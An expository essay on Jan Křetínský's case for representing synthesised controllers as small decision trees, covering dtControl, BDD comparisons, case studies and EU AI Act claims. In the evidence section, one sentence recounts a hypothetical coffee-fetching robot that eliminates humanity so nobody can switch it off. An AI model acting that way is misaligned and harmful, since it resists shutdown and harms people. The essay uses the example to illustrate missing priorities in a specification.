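# Jan Křetínský's case for explainable controllers

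## What Křetínský argues and what a controller is

Jan Křetínský is a computer scientist who works on verification, the mathematical checking of whether a system meets its specification. For about a decade, he and various co-authors have argued that when a program works out how a machine should behave, the result should be in a form people can read, and that a small decision tree is usually the best form available. He is a full professor at Masaryk University in Brno and a professor at the Technical University of Munich, according to the *Homepage of Jan Křetínský*. The page for his research group at Masaryk, the *Learning in Verification Laboratory (LiVe Lab)*, describes work that combines machine learning with the analysis, verification and control of complex systems. He has promoted that combination since 2013, according to the biography for his talk *Learning and Guessing Winning Policies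 in LTL Synthesis via Semantics* (2024).

### Controllers, and why they come out as tables

A controller is a rule that specifies which action or actions to take in each state of a system. The papers also call it a strategy, a policy or a scheduler. For example, in a heated room, the state is the temperature in whole degrees, from 0 to 31, and the actions are "heat" and "off". Suppose that ten minutes of heating warm the room by one degree with probability 0.9, that ten minutes without heating cool it by one degree with probability 0.3, and that the temperature otherwise stays the same. This is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a choice of actions in each, and a function $\delta$ that gives, for every state $s$ and action $a$, the probabilities $\delta(s,a)$ of the possible next states.

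Controller synthesis means automatically computing a controller from the model and a goal, such as bringing the room to between 18 and 20 degrees and keeping it there. This is usually done with a model checker, a program that computes whether, or with what probability, a model meets a formal property. Storm and PRISM are well-known examples. For a goal like this one, a controller's value is the probability of achieving the goal under that controller. A controller is optimal if no other has a better value from the initial state, and ε-optimal if its value there is within ε of the best.

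In the heating problem, the controller should heat at 18 degrees or below, because at 18 an idle heater risks a drop to 17. It should switch the heater off at 20 degrees or above. At 19 either action is fine. A controller that leaves such choices open is called permissive. Reducing the choices, for instance by always switching off at 19, is called determinisation.

A model checker would typically deliver this answer as 32 rows, one per temperature. It computes what to do in each state separately, and the task doesn't favour answers that follow a pattern across states. Each added variable multiplies the number of rows. If the model includes the outdoor temperature (another 32 values), the hour of the day and whether the window is open, the table grows to 49,152 rows, even if a sensible rule has hardly changed. Covering every state is useful, though, when something goes wrong. Kiesbye, Grover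 and colleagues (2022), in *Planning via model checking with decision-tree controllers*, contrast a planner, whose plan needs replacing as soon as a fault occurs, with a model checker, whose "universal" plan covers all circumstances.

In realistic cases the tables become unmanageably large. *dtControl 2.0* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2021) started from a table of 300,000 lines, taking up 418 megabytes, for a cruise control that must keep a car from ever hitting the one in front. One traffic controller among the benchmarks in *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams* (Chakraborty, Dubslaff and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 16 million states. Křetínský is a co-author of all three papers.

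Verification researchers usually compress such tables into binary decision diagrams (BDDs). A BDD encodes the state as a string of bits, tests the bits one at a time in a fixed order, and merges identical parts of the diagram. Suppose the heating controller heats at 18 degrees or below and switches off above that. A temperature from 0 to 31 takes five bits, and 18 and 19 differ only in the last one, so the BDD needs five tests, none of which means anything to a heating engineer.

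A decision tree tests the state itself. Each inner node holds a predicate, a yes-or-no test such as "temperature is at most 18". A reader starts at the root, follows the answers down and finds the action at a leaf. The heating controller needs only one predicate and two leaves, so its tree has three nodes. The permissive version, with its free choice at 19 degrees, needs a second predicate and has five nodes. These papers mostly measure how explainable a controller is by counting nodes.

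### The claims

The argument starts with writing controllers by hand, which Chakraborty and colleagues call very error-prone because the systems are complex and often safety-critical. With synthesis, people only have to write the specification, but they cannot read the controller it produces. Chakraborty and colleagues consider this a fundamental obstacle to using such controllers, because an engineer has to maintain the system, adapt it and defend it in certification, and is unlikely to accept a controller that makes no sense to her.

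Ashok and colleagues had made a stronger claim in 2021. They wrote that controllers should be explainable because "only then" can engineers understand, trust and implement them, authorities certify them, or anyone use them in debugging. But authorities already certify aircraft software that no single person could read through, and the sentence's one citation is to an earlier paper that Křetínský co-wrote. The weaker claim that readable controllers make all of this easier is more plausible and would justify the research just as well.

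Ashok and colleagues keep two other demands separate from explainability. A controller should be small and fast enough for embedded devices, which may have a few kilobytes of memory. It should also do well on any secondary goal, such as saving energy. Small size and explainability can conflict with doing well on a secondary goal. One of their compression techniques produced a cruise control that is safe, tiny and easy to explain, but only ever slows the car down.

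Chakraborty and colleagues give two criteria for an explainable representation. It should be intuitive, with decision entities small enough for human working memory, and its formalism should be simple enough for a reader to relate the decisions to real states of the system. BDDs fail the second criterion because they use bits. Decision trees meet both, at least when read one node at a time. But a reader who wants to understand the whole controller has to keep more than one node in mind, and one of the benchmark trees in the same paper contains 85,685 tests, each about as simple as the one for the heating.

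The move from these criteria to counting nodes relies on Occam's razor. Chakraborty and colleagues appeal to the principle that the best explanation is the smallest one. Their co-author Clemens Dubslaff did the same in a 2024 talk on joint work with Křetínský and others, and concluded that every reduction in size also improves explainability, according to the summary by Jansen, Kochenderfer and colleagues in *Artificial Intelligence and Formal Methods Join Forces for Reliable Autonomy*. That conclusion seems hasty, because Occam's razor is normally a rule for choosing between rival hypotheses, and two trees for the same controller are not rival hypotheses. Whether the smaller tree is easier to understand is a question about people, and the answer is probably yes, up to a point, but a tree can also shrink because its predicates have become harder. In *dtControl 2+ε* (2026), the newest paper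 in the series, Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues concede that comprehensibility depends on the complexity of predicates as well as on size. They treat trees of at most 15 nodes as being of "explainable size", which looks like a working convention.

Křetínský's current project extends the case from synthesised controllers to machine learning. It is called InOVationCS, short for Intelligence-Oriented Verification & Controller Synthesis, and the European Research Council funds it from June 2025 to May 2030. According to the objective published by CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, the black-box nature of systems built on machine learning makes them harder to verify and "not explainable enough to be responsibly deployed". The objective calls for "a paradigm shift towards explainability" and more use of the structure that intelligent designers put into real problems.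 Explainability is partly meant to improve synthesis, whether or not a person reads the result, because this structure gives learning algorithms more information with which to produce reliable controllers for larger systems.

The project texts also suggest that unreadable output may not be the main obstacle to adopting synthesis. Masaryk University's *Intelligence-Oriented Verification&Controller Synthesis* page, which uses cruise control and pacemakers as examples, notes that industry adopted hardware verification in the 1990s but still has not adopted controller synthesis. The CORDIS text attributes this to scalability problems. If scalability is the bigger obstacle, readable trees alone will not bring synthesis into industry.

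In his own talks, Křetínský has made the case more briefly. In *Learning Small Strategies Fast*, a talk at the Alan Turing Institute in January 2018, Křetínský (2018) gave "small and readable strategies" and speed as two examples of what machine learning can offer verification. In his slides, he shows an explicit table, a BDD and a decision tree side by side. He credits formal methods with precision and learning with scale and simpler solutions, and ends by asking how far verification should compromise on its guarantees. He says that representing strategies requires no compromise. The abstract of his October 2024 talk, on synthesis from goals in linear temporal logic (a language for requirements that unfold over time), lists the explainability of controllers among the applications of learning, but he does not develop the point in the slides. The arguments from trust and certification come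 from the joint papers.

### The legal claim

Kinská and colleagues add that explainability "may even become a legal requirement" where AI techniques help to produce a controller. Chakraborty and colleagues had gone further and written of "legally binding explainability of learnt controllers", but their references do not support the phrase. They cite the European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines, a 2020 draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act, none of which is legally binding.

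EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, dates the Act that grew out of the proposal to 13 June 2024. Article 13 obliges providers to make high-risk AI systems transparent enough for the organisations that deploy them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. When a deployer relies on certain high-risk systems for a decision that significantly affects a person, Article 86 gives that person the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right does not extend to safety components of critical infrastructure, including road traffic. Article 50 covers disclosure, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine, and has little to do with a controller's logic. No article prescribes a decision tree or any other format, though a readable tree would be one sensible way to satisfy Article 13.

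As of December 2026, Article 13 does not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July and delayed the duties for high-risk systems. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. The disclosure duties generally took effect on 2 August 2026, as the law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. Article 86 has applied since the same date, going by the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. But the delay also covers the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so its right to an explanation will probably have little effect before December 2027.

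Even the later dates may matter less for the controllers in these papers than they seem to. According to the commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the amendment takes AI in machinery out of the Act's full high-risk regime and requires the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules instead. Cars were under sector law from the start. It is also debatable whether a table that a model checker computes from a hand-written model counts as an "AI system" under the Act. It is therefore premature to say "legally binding", though "may become a legal requirement" is fair.

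### What would count as evidence

These papers tend to discuss trust, debugging, certification and deployment together, but evidence for one provides little support for the others.

Evidence about trust has to come from studies with people. An experimenter could present the same controller to engineers as a tree, a table or a BDD, ask them to predict its next action or pick out a faulty version, and compare the results. Greater confidence in one format would prove little by itself, since a neat diagram can make a bad controller look good.

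A correctly synthesised controller already meets its formal goal in its model, so the bugs left for a reader to find are mostly in the model or the goal. This is why Kinská and colleagues say that explaining the controller helps to validate the whole modelling process. In his contribution to the report by Jansen and colleagues, Křetínský illustrated the problem of unstated priorities between specifications with a robot that is told to fetch coffee and eliminates the human race so that nobody can switch it off first. He was not discussing decision trees, but anyone who found that action at a leaf of one would know that something was missing from the goal. Good evidence that trees help with debugging would be actual faults that people found by reading one, preferably compared with what simulation or further model checking would have caught. Ashok and colleagues report one such fault, in the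 cruise-control model.

Evidence that decision trees help with certification would have to come from outside the research group, from an authority that accepted a tree as part of a safety case, or at least from an assessor who could say what work the tree had saved her. The guarantee comes from the synthesis and holds whether or not anyone can read the result, provided the conversion to a tree preserves it. A readable tree could add some assurance that the guarantee is about the right system.

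Deployment means two different things in this literature. In the InOVationCS objective, "responsibly deployed" is tied to trust and certification. Ashok and colleagues mean fitting a controller into a small device, which depends on its size in bytes and its running time on that hardware, not on whether a person can read it. Their tool can export a tree as nested if-else statements in C, which suits such devices, but they acknowledge that BDDs are also easy to implement in hardware. Node count is only a rough guide to the memory and time a controller needs, since a single node can hold anything from a comparison of two whole numbers to a trigonometric formula.

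## Turning a complete controller into a readable tree

Křetínský and his co-authors convert tables into trees with an open-source program, dtControl. Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues presented the first version in *dtControl* (2020), and version 2.0 followed in 2021 with more kinds of predicate and a graphical interface. The program reads a controller already synthesised by a tool such as Storm, PRISM or Uppaal Stratego and searches for a shorter way to write it down.

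### Splitting the table

dtControl starts with the full table of states and the actions allowed in each. If all the states have the same set of allowed actions, it creates a leaf with that set and stops. Otherwise it picks a predicate, divides the states into those that satisfy it and those that don't, and repeats the procedure on each group.

To pick the predicate, it compares impurity, a measure of how mixed the allowed sets are within a group. The default measure is Shannon's entropy. For a group of states $C$, let $n_B$ be the number of states whose allowed set is exactly $B$. Then

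$$H(C) = -\sum_{B} \frac{n_B}{|C|}\log_2\frac{n_B}{|C|}$$

This is zero if all the states agree, and largest if no two do. A predicate $\rho$ that splits $C$ into $C_1$ and $C_2$ has the impurity

$$\mathrm{ent}(\rho, C) = \frac{|C_1|}{|C|}H(C_1) + \frac{|C_2|}{|C|}H(C_2)$$

and dtControl takes the predicate with the lowest value.

For example, suppose a heating controller has to keep the heater off while the window is open, and that there are only eight states:

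| Temperature | Window closed | Window open |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | heat | off |
| 18 | heat | off |
| 19 | heat or off | off |
| 20 | off | off |

Five states allow only "off", two allow only "heat" and one allows both, so the entropy is about 1.30. Testing whether the window is open splits the states in half. The four open-window states all allow only "off" (entropy 0) and the four closed-window states have an entropy of 1.5, so the impurity is ½ · 0 + ½ · 1.5 = 0.75. "Temperature is at most 18" has an impurity of 0.91, and the other temperature thresholds have higher values, so the window test goes at the root. On the closed side, "at most 18" splits off the two "heat" states and "at most 19" separates the last two. The finished tree has three tests and four leaves.

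This procedure is greedy, meaning it chooses the best next split and never revises earlier ones. The resulting tree can be larger than necessary, but finding the smallest possible tree is NP-complete.

### Why the tree should overfit

dtControl keeps splitting until every leaf has an entropy of zero, so the tree fits the table perfectly. In machine learning this is usually a bad sign, because the tree will have memorised noise and will do worse on new data. Here the table covers every state in the model, so there is no new data, and a rare exception that an ordinary learner would smooth over may be the one state in which the car has to brake. In the 2021 tests, Ashok and colleagues also tried a variant of entropy meant partly to prevent overfitting, but it gave larger trees, for instance 416 nodes instead of 222 for a wireless network protocol.

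An exact tree allows the same actions as the table in every state, so anything the model checker proved about the table is also true of the tree, and the tree needs no separate safety check. Schilling, Lukina and colleagues prove in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* that checking the safety of a system controlled by a given decision tree is undecidable even for the simplest dynamics, so no algorithm can settle every case. The guarantee still depends on the model and on how the continuous world was divided into finitely many states.

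### Richer predicates and fewer options

The simplest predicates compare one variable with a constant, as in "temperature is at most 18". They are called axis-aligned because each one splits the state space at a right angle to one axis. Only finitely many are worth trying, and they are easy to read, but following a slanted boundary takes many of them, arranged in steps. A linear predicate, such as $2x + 3y \le 7$, can follow a slanted boundary in one test, but its coefficients usually come from a heuristic and may mean nothing to an engineer.

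Categorical predicates are for variables without a natural order, like colours or the phases of a protocol. If red is 0, blue is 1 and green is 2, no single threshold can separate red and green from blue, so dtControl 2.0 branches on the values themselves and groups those that behave alike. Algebraic predicates can contain any formula, including logarithms and trigonometric functions. No program can try every formula, so the user supplies templates from domain knowledge and dtControl fills in the unknown coefficients.

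An expert can also choose the predicate at each node by hand after seeing each candidate's impurity, or rebuild one part of a finished tree. She can instead give complicated predicates a lower priority. With a priority of ½, a linear predicate has to be at least twice as good as an axis-aligned one to be chosen.

Determinisation often saves far more nodes. In the heating table, the closed-window states at 19 and 20 degrees have different allowed sets, but both sets include "off". If dtControl may drop options, it can cover both states with a single leaf, "off", and the tree shrinks from seven nodes to five. Ordinary entropy is a poor guide to these savings because it treats "heat or off" and "off" as no more alike than "heat" and "off". The 2020 version therefore gives each state whichever of its allowed actions is most frequent in the group. Version 2.0 instead uses an impurity measure that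 favours grouping states that share an action.

The best result in the 2020 paper is for a building with ten rooms and heaters in only two of them. A standard tree for the permissive controller had 8,648 tests. Ashok and colleagues used determinisation to reduce it to three tests, which involve the temperatures of just two rooms. They point out that the building therefore needs two temperature sensors instead of ten, which would be hard to see in a table of 26,244 states.

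Determinisation always preserves safety, because if every allowed action keeps the system safe, so does any selection from them. It may not preserve goals that require reaching something, since the remaining actions might take the system round in circles. Safety may be the only property it preserves, as the cruise control shows.

### The cruise control, worked through

According to the 2021 paper, the BDD for the cruise control's 300,000-line table has 1,448 nodes, although the paper's results list that figure for a determinised BDD. Chakraborty and colleagues later counted 2,115 tests in a BDD for the full permissive controller. A standard decision tree has 987 nodes. Determinisation reduces the tree to three nodes and gives the controller that only ever slows the car down.

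There is also a tree with 11 nodes that gives up nothing: it allows every action that the table allows. Its predicates come from the equations of motion. Let $v_o$ be the speed of our car, $v_f$ the speed of the car in front and $d$ the distance between them. In each one-second step, each car has an acceleration $a_o$ or $a_f$ of −2, 0 or 2. After a time $t$ the distance is

$$d_{new} = d + (v_f - v_o)\,t + \tfrac{1}{2}(a_f - a_o)\,t^2$$

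Whether our car can safely accelerate for the next second depends on the worst case, in which the front car immediately brakes to the lowest speed in the model, $v_{min}$. Our car accelerates for one second and then also brakes to $v_{min}$. After that, the distance between the cars stays constant, and accelerating is safe if this distance is at least the required safety distance, $d_{safe}$.

It's easiest to measure both speeds from $v_{min}$, with $u = v_o - v_{min}$ and $w = v_f - v_{min}$. Relative to something moving at $v_{min}$, the front car covers $w^2/4$ while braking, because it needs $w/2$ seconds and its average speed is $w/2$. Our car covers $u + 1$ in its second of acceleration and then $(u+2)^2/4$ while braking. Accelerating is therefore safe if

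$$d + \frac{w^2}{4} - (u+1) - \frac{(u+2)^2}{4} \;=\; d + \frac{w^2 - u^2}{4} - 2u - 2 \;\ge\; d_{safe}$$

If our car instead keeps its speed for that second, the same reasoning gives $d + (w^2 - u^2)/4 - u \ge d_{safe}$. Suppose the lowest speed is −6 (cars in this model can reverse), the safety distance is 5 and both cars are driving at 10. Then our car may accelerate if the distance is at least 39 and may keep its speed if the distance is at least 21. Otherwise it has to brake. The tree consists of these two tests and a few simple ones for a car that is already at its highest or lowest speed.

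Jüngermann, Křetínský and Weininger (2023), in *Algebraically explainable controllers*, write the main test out as a polynomial in the original variables. (Their version lacks a factor of ½ in one term, which turns the 2 into a 4.)

Reading a small tree for this controller exposed a bug. The car slowed down when the car in front was far away. Jüngermann and colleagues explain that the sensor had a range of 200, and once the front car had left that range, the model allowed a new car to appear at its edge at any speed, even reversing at 10. A car driving at 20 takes 15 seconds to brake to −10 and gets 225 closer to the reversing car in that time. The range of 200 was therefore too short, and the controller was right to slow down under this model. One corrected version extends the range to 300. The other extends it to 250 and raises the lowest speed to −6.

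People found this real modelling error by reading a tree, which is the kind of evidence the debugging claim needs. But the readers were the tool's own developers, and the papers differ on which tree it was. The 2020 paper attributes the discovery to a controller "with very few nodes", and the 2021 paper attributes it to the tree with 11 nodes. The three-node tree could hardly have revealed the bug, since it brakes at every distance. Nobody compared reading the tree with running a simulation, where a car slowing down on an open road would probably also have looked odd.

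### How small the trees get

For the 2021 comparison, Ashok and colleagues built 20 BDDs for each controller and kept the smallest. These are some of the results, in nodes. The first four controllers are determinised.

| Controller | States | BDD | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating in ten rooms | 26,244 | 128 | 7 |
| Cruise control | 295,615 | 1,448 | 3 |
| traffic_30m | 16,639,662 | none within 3 hours | 97 |
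| truck_trailer | 1,386,211 | 18,186 | 31,499 |
| echoring | 104,892 | 43,165 | 1,543 |
| pnueli-zuck | 303,427 | 50,128 | 150,341 |

The last two rows come from a set of 19 controllers that Storm computed for standard benchmarks. The tree is the smallest representation for 14 of them (13 in the paper's text) and the BDD is the smallest for three. For the other two, the tree and the BDD are both larger than the original table. Trees compress poorly where neighbouring states need different actions, because few states can be grouped. Storm also exports only one action per state, so there is nothing to determinise.

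A tree can be smaller than a BDD and still be too large to read. Kinská and colleagues later used a limit of 15 nodes for explainable trees. By that limit, four of the seven determinised trees in the 2021 paper would count as explainable, but none of the 19 from Storm would, since the smallest has 23 nodes.

### Finding the formulas automatically

The 11-node tree for cruise control needed a person who could work out the physics. An earlier handmade tree had 25 nodes. In 2023, Jüngermann and colleagues automated this step with support vector machines, a learning method that finds the boundary with the widest margin between two classes of points. They add all squares and products of the state variables to the table as extra columns. A linear boundary in the enlarged table is a quadratic one in the original variables, so they can use the fast linear version of the method. The general version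 hadn't finished after an hour.

The raw formulas were unreadable, with up to 25 terms and coefficients to six decimal places. dtControl removes variables that make no difference, retrains without the smallest terms, and rounds the remaining coefficients as far as it can without moving a state to the wrong side of the split. Rounding can introduce numerical errors, so it checks the finished tree against every state and reports any mistakes.

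For one corrected version of the cruise control, this produced a tree with 11 nodes, compared with 369 for the best linear predicates and 869 for axis-aligned ones. It also recovered the coefficients of the handmade test: with $v_{min} = -6$, both have $-5v_o$, $3v_f$ and a quarter of each square. (The constant, printed as +19.5, should evidently be negative.)

A permissive tree needs at least one leaf for each distinct set of allowed actions, so $k$ distinct sets require at least $2k - 1$ nodes. The new method reached this minimum for 10 of 28 controllers, whereas linear predicates had reached it for two. However, the minimal tree for the ten-room heating controller has 49 nodes and predicates with up to 35 terms, and Jüngermann and colleagues concede that it is "not particularly explainable". The minimum is 475 nodes for a helicopter controller and 1,839 for truck_trailer. No choice of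 predicates will make those two trees readable if they must stay fully permissive.

### Sharing repeated parts

A tree has to repeat a group of tests wherever it needs them, while a BDD stores the group once. The predicate decision diagrams of Chakraborty and colleagues combine this sharing with readable predicates. Their method builds a BDD whose yes-or-no variables are the predicates from a finished tree. It then looks for a better order of the predicates and deletes impossible branches, such as one for temperatures that are at most 19 but above 20. Finally, it can choose any action for states that never occur, which helps simplify the diagram.

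On average, the diagrams have 16% fewer tests than the trees. Most of that saving comes from the ten-room heating controller, which shrinks from 8,648 tests to 344. Without it, the average saving is only about 4%. Eight of the 25 diagrams are smaller than the tree, eight are the same size and nine are larger. For pnueli-zuck, the diagram has 72,192 tests, still more than the 59,217 in the ordinary BDD. Sharing seems well worth trying on large, repetitive controllers, but it doesn't replace trees in general.

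### Controllers with memory

All of these trees look only at the current state. That isn't enough if the controller can't see the whole state, like a mouse in a maze that sees only the walls around it and so can't tell similar cells apart. Such a controller may have to remember something about where it has been. A common solution is a Mealy machine, which has a small number of memory nodes. Each node has one table that gives the action for each observation and another that gives the next memory node.

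In *Explainable Representation of Finite-Memory Policies for POMDPs Using Decision Trees*, Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) replace both kinds of table with decision trees without changing the controller's behaviour. In the maze, the mouse goes up and left until it recognises where it is, then switches to a second memory node and heads for the cheese. The trees never test whether the mouse can go up, so the controller doesn't need that observation. In benchmarks where the controller has to reach its target with certainty, the memory tables have on average 13.5 times as many rows as their trees have nodes, and the action tables have 1.7 times as many. In a second set of benchmarks, the factors are 5.54 and 1.66.

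In the full version of their paper, Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) write that it is easy to read off English sentences that completely describe the rules, but that these are not yet an intuitive explanation. A person still had to recognize that a list of moves south, east, north and west meant "we are going in circles". They add that this insight was possible with the trees but not with the original tables. However, they were judging their own case studies, by whether they themselves had an "aha" moment.

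### A tree on a working robot

In 2022, Kiesbye and colleagues controlled a warehouse robot arm with a tree that dtControl had exported as C code. The arm picks clothes out of a box and puts them on a sorting tray. Grover (2024), a co-author, reprints their paper in his doctoral thesis, *Efficient Control via Reachability Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems*.

The model has 14 variables and 1,357,376 reachable states. PRISM computed the controller in about six seconds, and dtControl took another two and a half minutes to produce a tree with 213 tests. The compiled program is 24.4 kilobytes and takes about 11 microseconds to choose an action. A conventional planner took 0.094 seconds to produce a whole plan of about nine actions from an automatically translated model, and 2.9 seconds from a handwritten one. Per action, the tree is roughly a thousand times faster than the faster of these two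 results. The difference hardly matters for this robot, since one pick takes about 30 seconds. The program ran on a six-core PC with 32 gigabytes of memory, so the trial didn't test whether it suits a small embedded chip.

Over two days in the warehouse, the robot handled 134 items and had 58 faults, such as grasping two items at once. The controller recovered from almost all of the faults without help, and according to Grover all 134 picks eventually succeeded. This is good evidence for having an action ready in every state, but weaker evidence for the value of readability, because the robot would have behaved identically with the original table, provided the lookup was fast enough.

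Readability mattered more before the trial, when the engineers were still improving the model. They had PRISM compute the probability of success from every physically possible state, and converted those probabilities into a second tree. A leaf with probability zero marked states from which the robot could not reach the goal. One such leaf covered items that the robot had detected but could not grasp, and the engineers fixed this by letting a human operator mark a grasping point. At first, only 7.4% of the states had a path to the goal. Six automatic recovery actions raised this to 40.8%, and four more that involve a human operator raised it to 100%.

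Grover writes that the tree made it easy to find the right recovery actions, because one branch groups many states with the same problem. He also admits that the experimental results don't show this. The paper has no comparison with engineers who worked from a plain list of failing states.

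## Leaving out decisions that hardly matter

dtControl's exact trees are often large because they reproduce the table's decision in every state, including states that the system almost never enters. Křetínský had worked on a way round this years earlier. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2015), in *Counterexample Explanation by Learning Small Strategies in Markov Decision Processes*, a paper he co-wrote, looked at counterexamples, which show how a system can violate a property it is meant to have. In a deterministic system, a single run that ends in a failure is enough. In an MDP, the counterexample is a controller whose choices make the failure as likely as possible. For a network protocol, these choices might be the worst possible timing and order of messages.

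Brázdil and colleagues argue that a simple counterexample helps a debugger more than "the most comprehensive, but incomprehensible" one, even if it causes the failure slightly less often. This is convincing for debugging. If the worst controller breaks a protocol with probability 0.2, one that breaks it with probability 0.198 demonstrates the fault just as well. They also write that their results carry over "immediately" to controllers that people want to build. That is less obvious, because losing one per cent there means worse performance or safety.

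### Weighting states by importance

To choose which decisions to keep, Brázdil and colleagues define the importance of a state $s$ under a controller $\sigma$ as

$$\mathrm{Imp}^{\sigma}(s) = \mathbb{P}^{\sigma}[\Diamond s \mid \Diamond F]$$

where $F$ is the set of failure states and $\Diamond$ means "eventually visits". This is the probability that a run visits $s$, given that it reaches a failure. In their worked example, the initial state has an importance of 1 and a side state has an importance of 5/995, or about 0.5%. A state that never leads to a failure has an importance of zero, however often the system visits it.

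Calculating exactly how likely a run that reaches a failure is to visit each state would be slow, so Brázdil and colleagues simulate the controller until 10,000 runs have reached a failure and count how many of those runs visited each state. They use the counts to weight the training data. If 7,000 runs visited a state, each action available there is included 7,000 times, labelled "good" if the controller allows it and "bad" if it doesn't. States that no run visited are left out. The learning algorithm then merges leaves that have few examples, so branches for rarely visited states tend to disappear first. Brázdil and colleagues prune as much as they can while keeping the failure probability within 1% of its maximum. Below a certain size, the trees suddenly become much less accurate.

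For zeroconf, a protocol that lets devices choose their own IP addresses, the tree has 7 nodes, compared with 409 for a BDD and 60,463 entries for the table. Another test used a mutual-exclusion protocol, which must stop two users from accessing two resources at the same time. The largest version has about 10¹³ states, too many for PRISM to hold in memory. Exploring only the states that simulations pointed to produced a controller covering 1,894 states and a tree with 19 nodes. The tree's relative error is 0.692%, so it violates the property with a probability of about 0.1986 instead of 0.2.

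But importance measures only how often runs pass through a state, not how much depends on the choice there. Every run may pass through a state where all the actions have the same result.

### Reading the fault off the tree

These trees classify pairs of a state and an action, and "good" means that the action helps to bring about the failure. The root of the zeroconf tree tests whether the action is receiving a reply to a broadcast. If it is, the action is bad, because the reply would resolve an address conflict. The next node tests whether the action is a host detecting a conflict. That action is good only if a clock variable is above zero, and all remaining actions are good. Brázdil and colleagues conclude that a conflict can remain unresolved if a host detects it too late.

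The mutual-exclusion tree takes more work to interpret. One part shows that user 1 should request resource 1 and user 2 should request resource 2. Another part singles out the scheduler's action for handling a communication request from user 1. Brázdil and colleagues found the fault by reading the model's source code for this action, which sometimes grants access in this situation when it should not. The violation happens only later, when user 1 accesses the resource.

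This is a realistic way to debug, but both models are standard benchmarks and the readers had designed the method themselves. The seven-node tree is also hard to read for its size, since one of its three predicates contains a whole line of PRISM code.

### Adding a guarantee

Simulations can miss an important state, so the 2015 method sometimes produces a tree that is too inaccurate, and the user has to start again. In July 2026, Kinská and colleagues presented dtControl 2+ε, which automates the checking. Given an MDP, a goal and ε, the tool searches for a small ε-optimal tree.

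The tool first has Storm build the model and compute the best value and an optimal controller. Storm's controller gives only one action per state, so the tool then adds other actions that are equally good.

A permissive controller can't always allow every optimal action, as a two-state example in the paper shows. In state $s$, action $l$ leads to the goal and action $r$ leads to state $t$. In $t$, action $r$ leads to the goal and action $l$ leads back to $s$. Every action has a value of 1, because the controller can still reach the goal with certainty afterwards. But a controller that picks $r$ in $s$ and $l$ in $t$ goes back and forth forever. Determinising a permissive controller can produce this kind of loop. There is also no single most permissive solution, because the controller can allow both actions in $s$ if it allows only $r$ in $t$, or both in $t$ if it allows only $l$ in $s$.

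For goals like this, dtControl 2+ε adds an optimal action only if it has some chance of bringing the system closer to the goal. In the example, this leaves $l$ in $s$ and $r$ in $t$, which requires a tree with three nodes. When all actions in a state have the same value, the tool also offers a random choice between them. In the example, choosing at random reaches the goal with probability ½ at each step, so the probability of not having reached it after $n$ steps is $(½)^n$. A tree with the single leaf "choose at random" is therefore optimal.

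Next, the tool deletes states where the decision doesn't matter. Some are unreachable under every controller that the remaining options permit. In others, every action is allowed, or every choice eventually leads to the same later state. The tool also deletes states with little agency. A state's agency is the difference between the highest and lowest probability of reaching the goal from it. If the agency is below ε, even the worst behaviour from there on lowers that probability by less than ε. These losses don't add up over several such states, because the agency of the first one limits the total loss from there on. Kinská and colleagues prove that any controller that follows the remaining entries is ε-optimal.

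Most of this reduction requires no imprecision. In one of the tool's three set-ups, an average of 0.13% of the states remain whether ε is 0 or 0.01. The allowed imprecision matters more in the later steps.

The tool then learns a tree much as its predecessor did, but it can also take predicates from the conditions in the model's source code. It can weight states by simulated visits, by agency or by the difference between the best and worst action. The last two address the weakness of importance. It may stop splitting before all the states in a leaf share the same action, in which case a weighted vote decides the action. To prune the tree, the tool tries replacing each test that has two leaves below it with a single leaf, and Storm computes the value of every resulting tree. The tool keeps the best one and repeats this until any further cut would exceed ε. Finally, Storm checks the whole tree.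 If stopping early has worsened its value too much, the tool builds the tree again and stops later.

Kinská and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a hillside that has to reach a repair site without hitting obstacles. Whichever way it moves, it has a 10% chance of sliding south instead. The exact dtControl tree has 33 nodes. Removing irrelevant states, such as a column that the optimal controller never enters, cuts the tree to 21 nodes and keeps it optimal. Allowing ε = 0.001 cuts it to five nodes. The robot now goes up to the top border, then right to the edge, then down. This rule is easy to remember, but it slightly raises the risk of repeatedly sliding into an obstacle on the way up.

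### How it compares with other tools

The main alternative is dtPaynt, which Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues from Brno University of Technology and Radboud University describe in *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025). It searches for the best controller that fits into a tree of a given depth, rather than starting from a finished controller. In their example, a robot needs 12.8 steps on average to leave a slippery maze under the optimal controller, which requires a tree of depth 4. With the best tree of depth 2, it needs 13.3 steps. In their experiments, dtPaynt also found optimal controllers of depth 2 in cases where the equally good controller that Storm happened to compute did not fit into a tree of depth 5.

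Such a search takes a lot of computation, but it can also shrink an existing tree. For a model with 1.5 million states, dtPaynt cut a dtControl tree from 236 tests to 22 and lost less than 1% of the performance. Křetínský co-wrote *Symbiotic Local Search for Small Decision Tree Policies in MDPs* (Andriushchenko, Ceska and colleagues, 2025), which builds on this with dtNESt, where dtControl constructs a tree and dtPaynt repeatedly shrinks parts of it.

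Kinská and colleagues compared dtControl 2+ε with three other tools on 38 benchmarks. They ran dtControl 2+ε in 12 configurations and took the smallest tree. It was small enough to count as explainable (at most 15 nodes) in 15 cases at ε = 0, in 28 at ε = 10⁻⁶ and in 30 at ε = 10⁻². At ε = 10⁻², 18 of the trees had a single node. dtControl 2 always produced larger trees than dtControl 2+ε, and they were more than 100 times as large in 12 cases. dtPaynt solved only 15 benchmarks and produced a larger tree in nine of them. dtNESt did best of the three, but its trees were at least twice as large in 23 cases.

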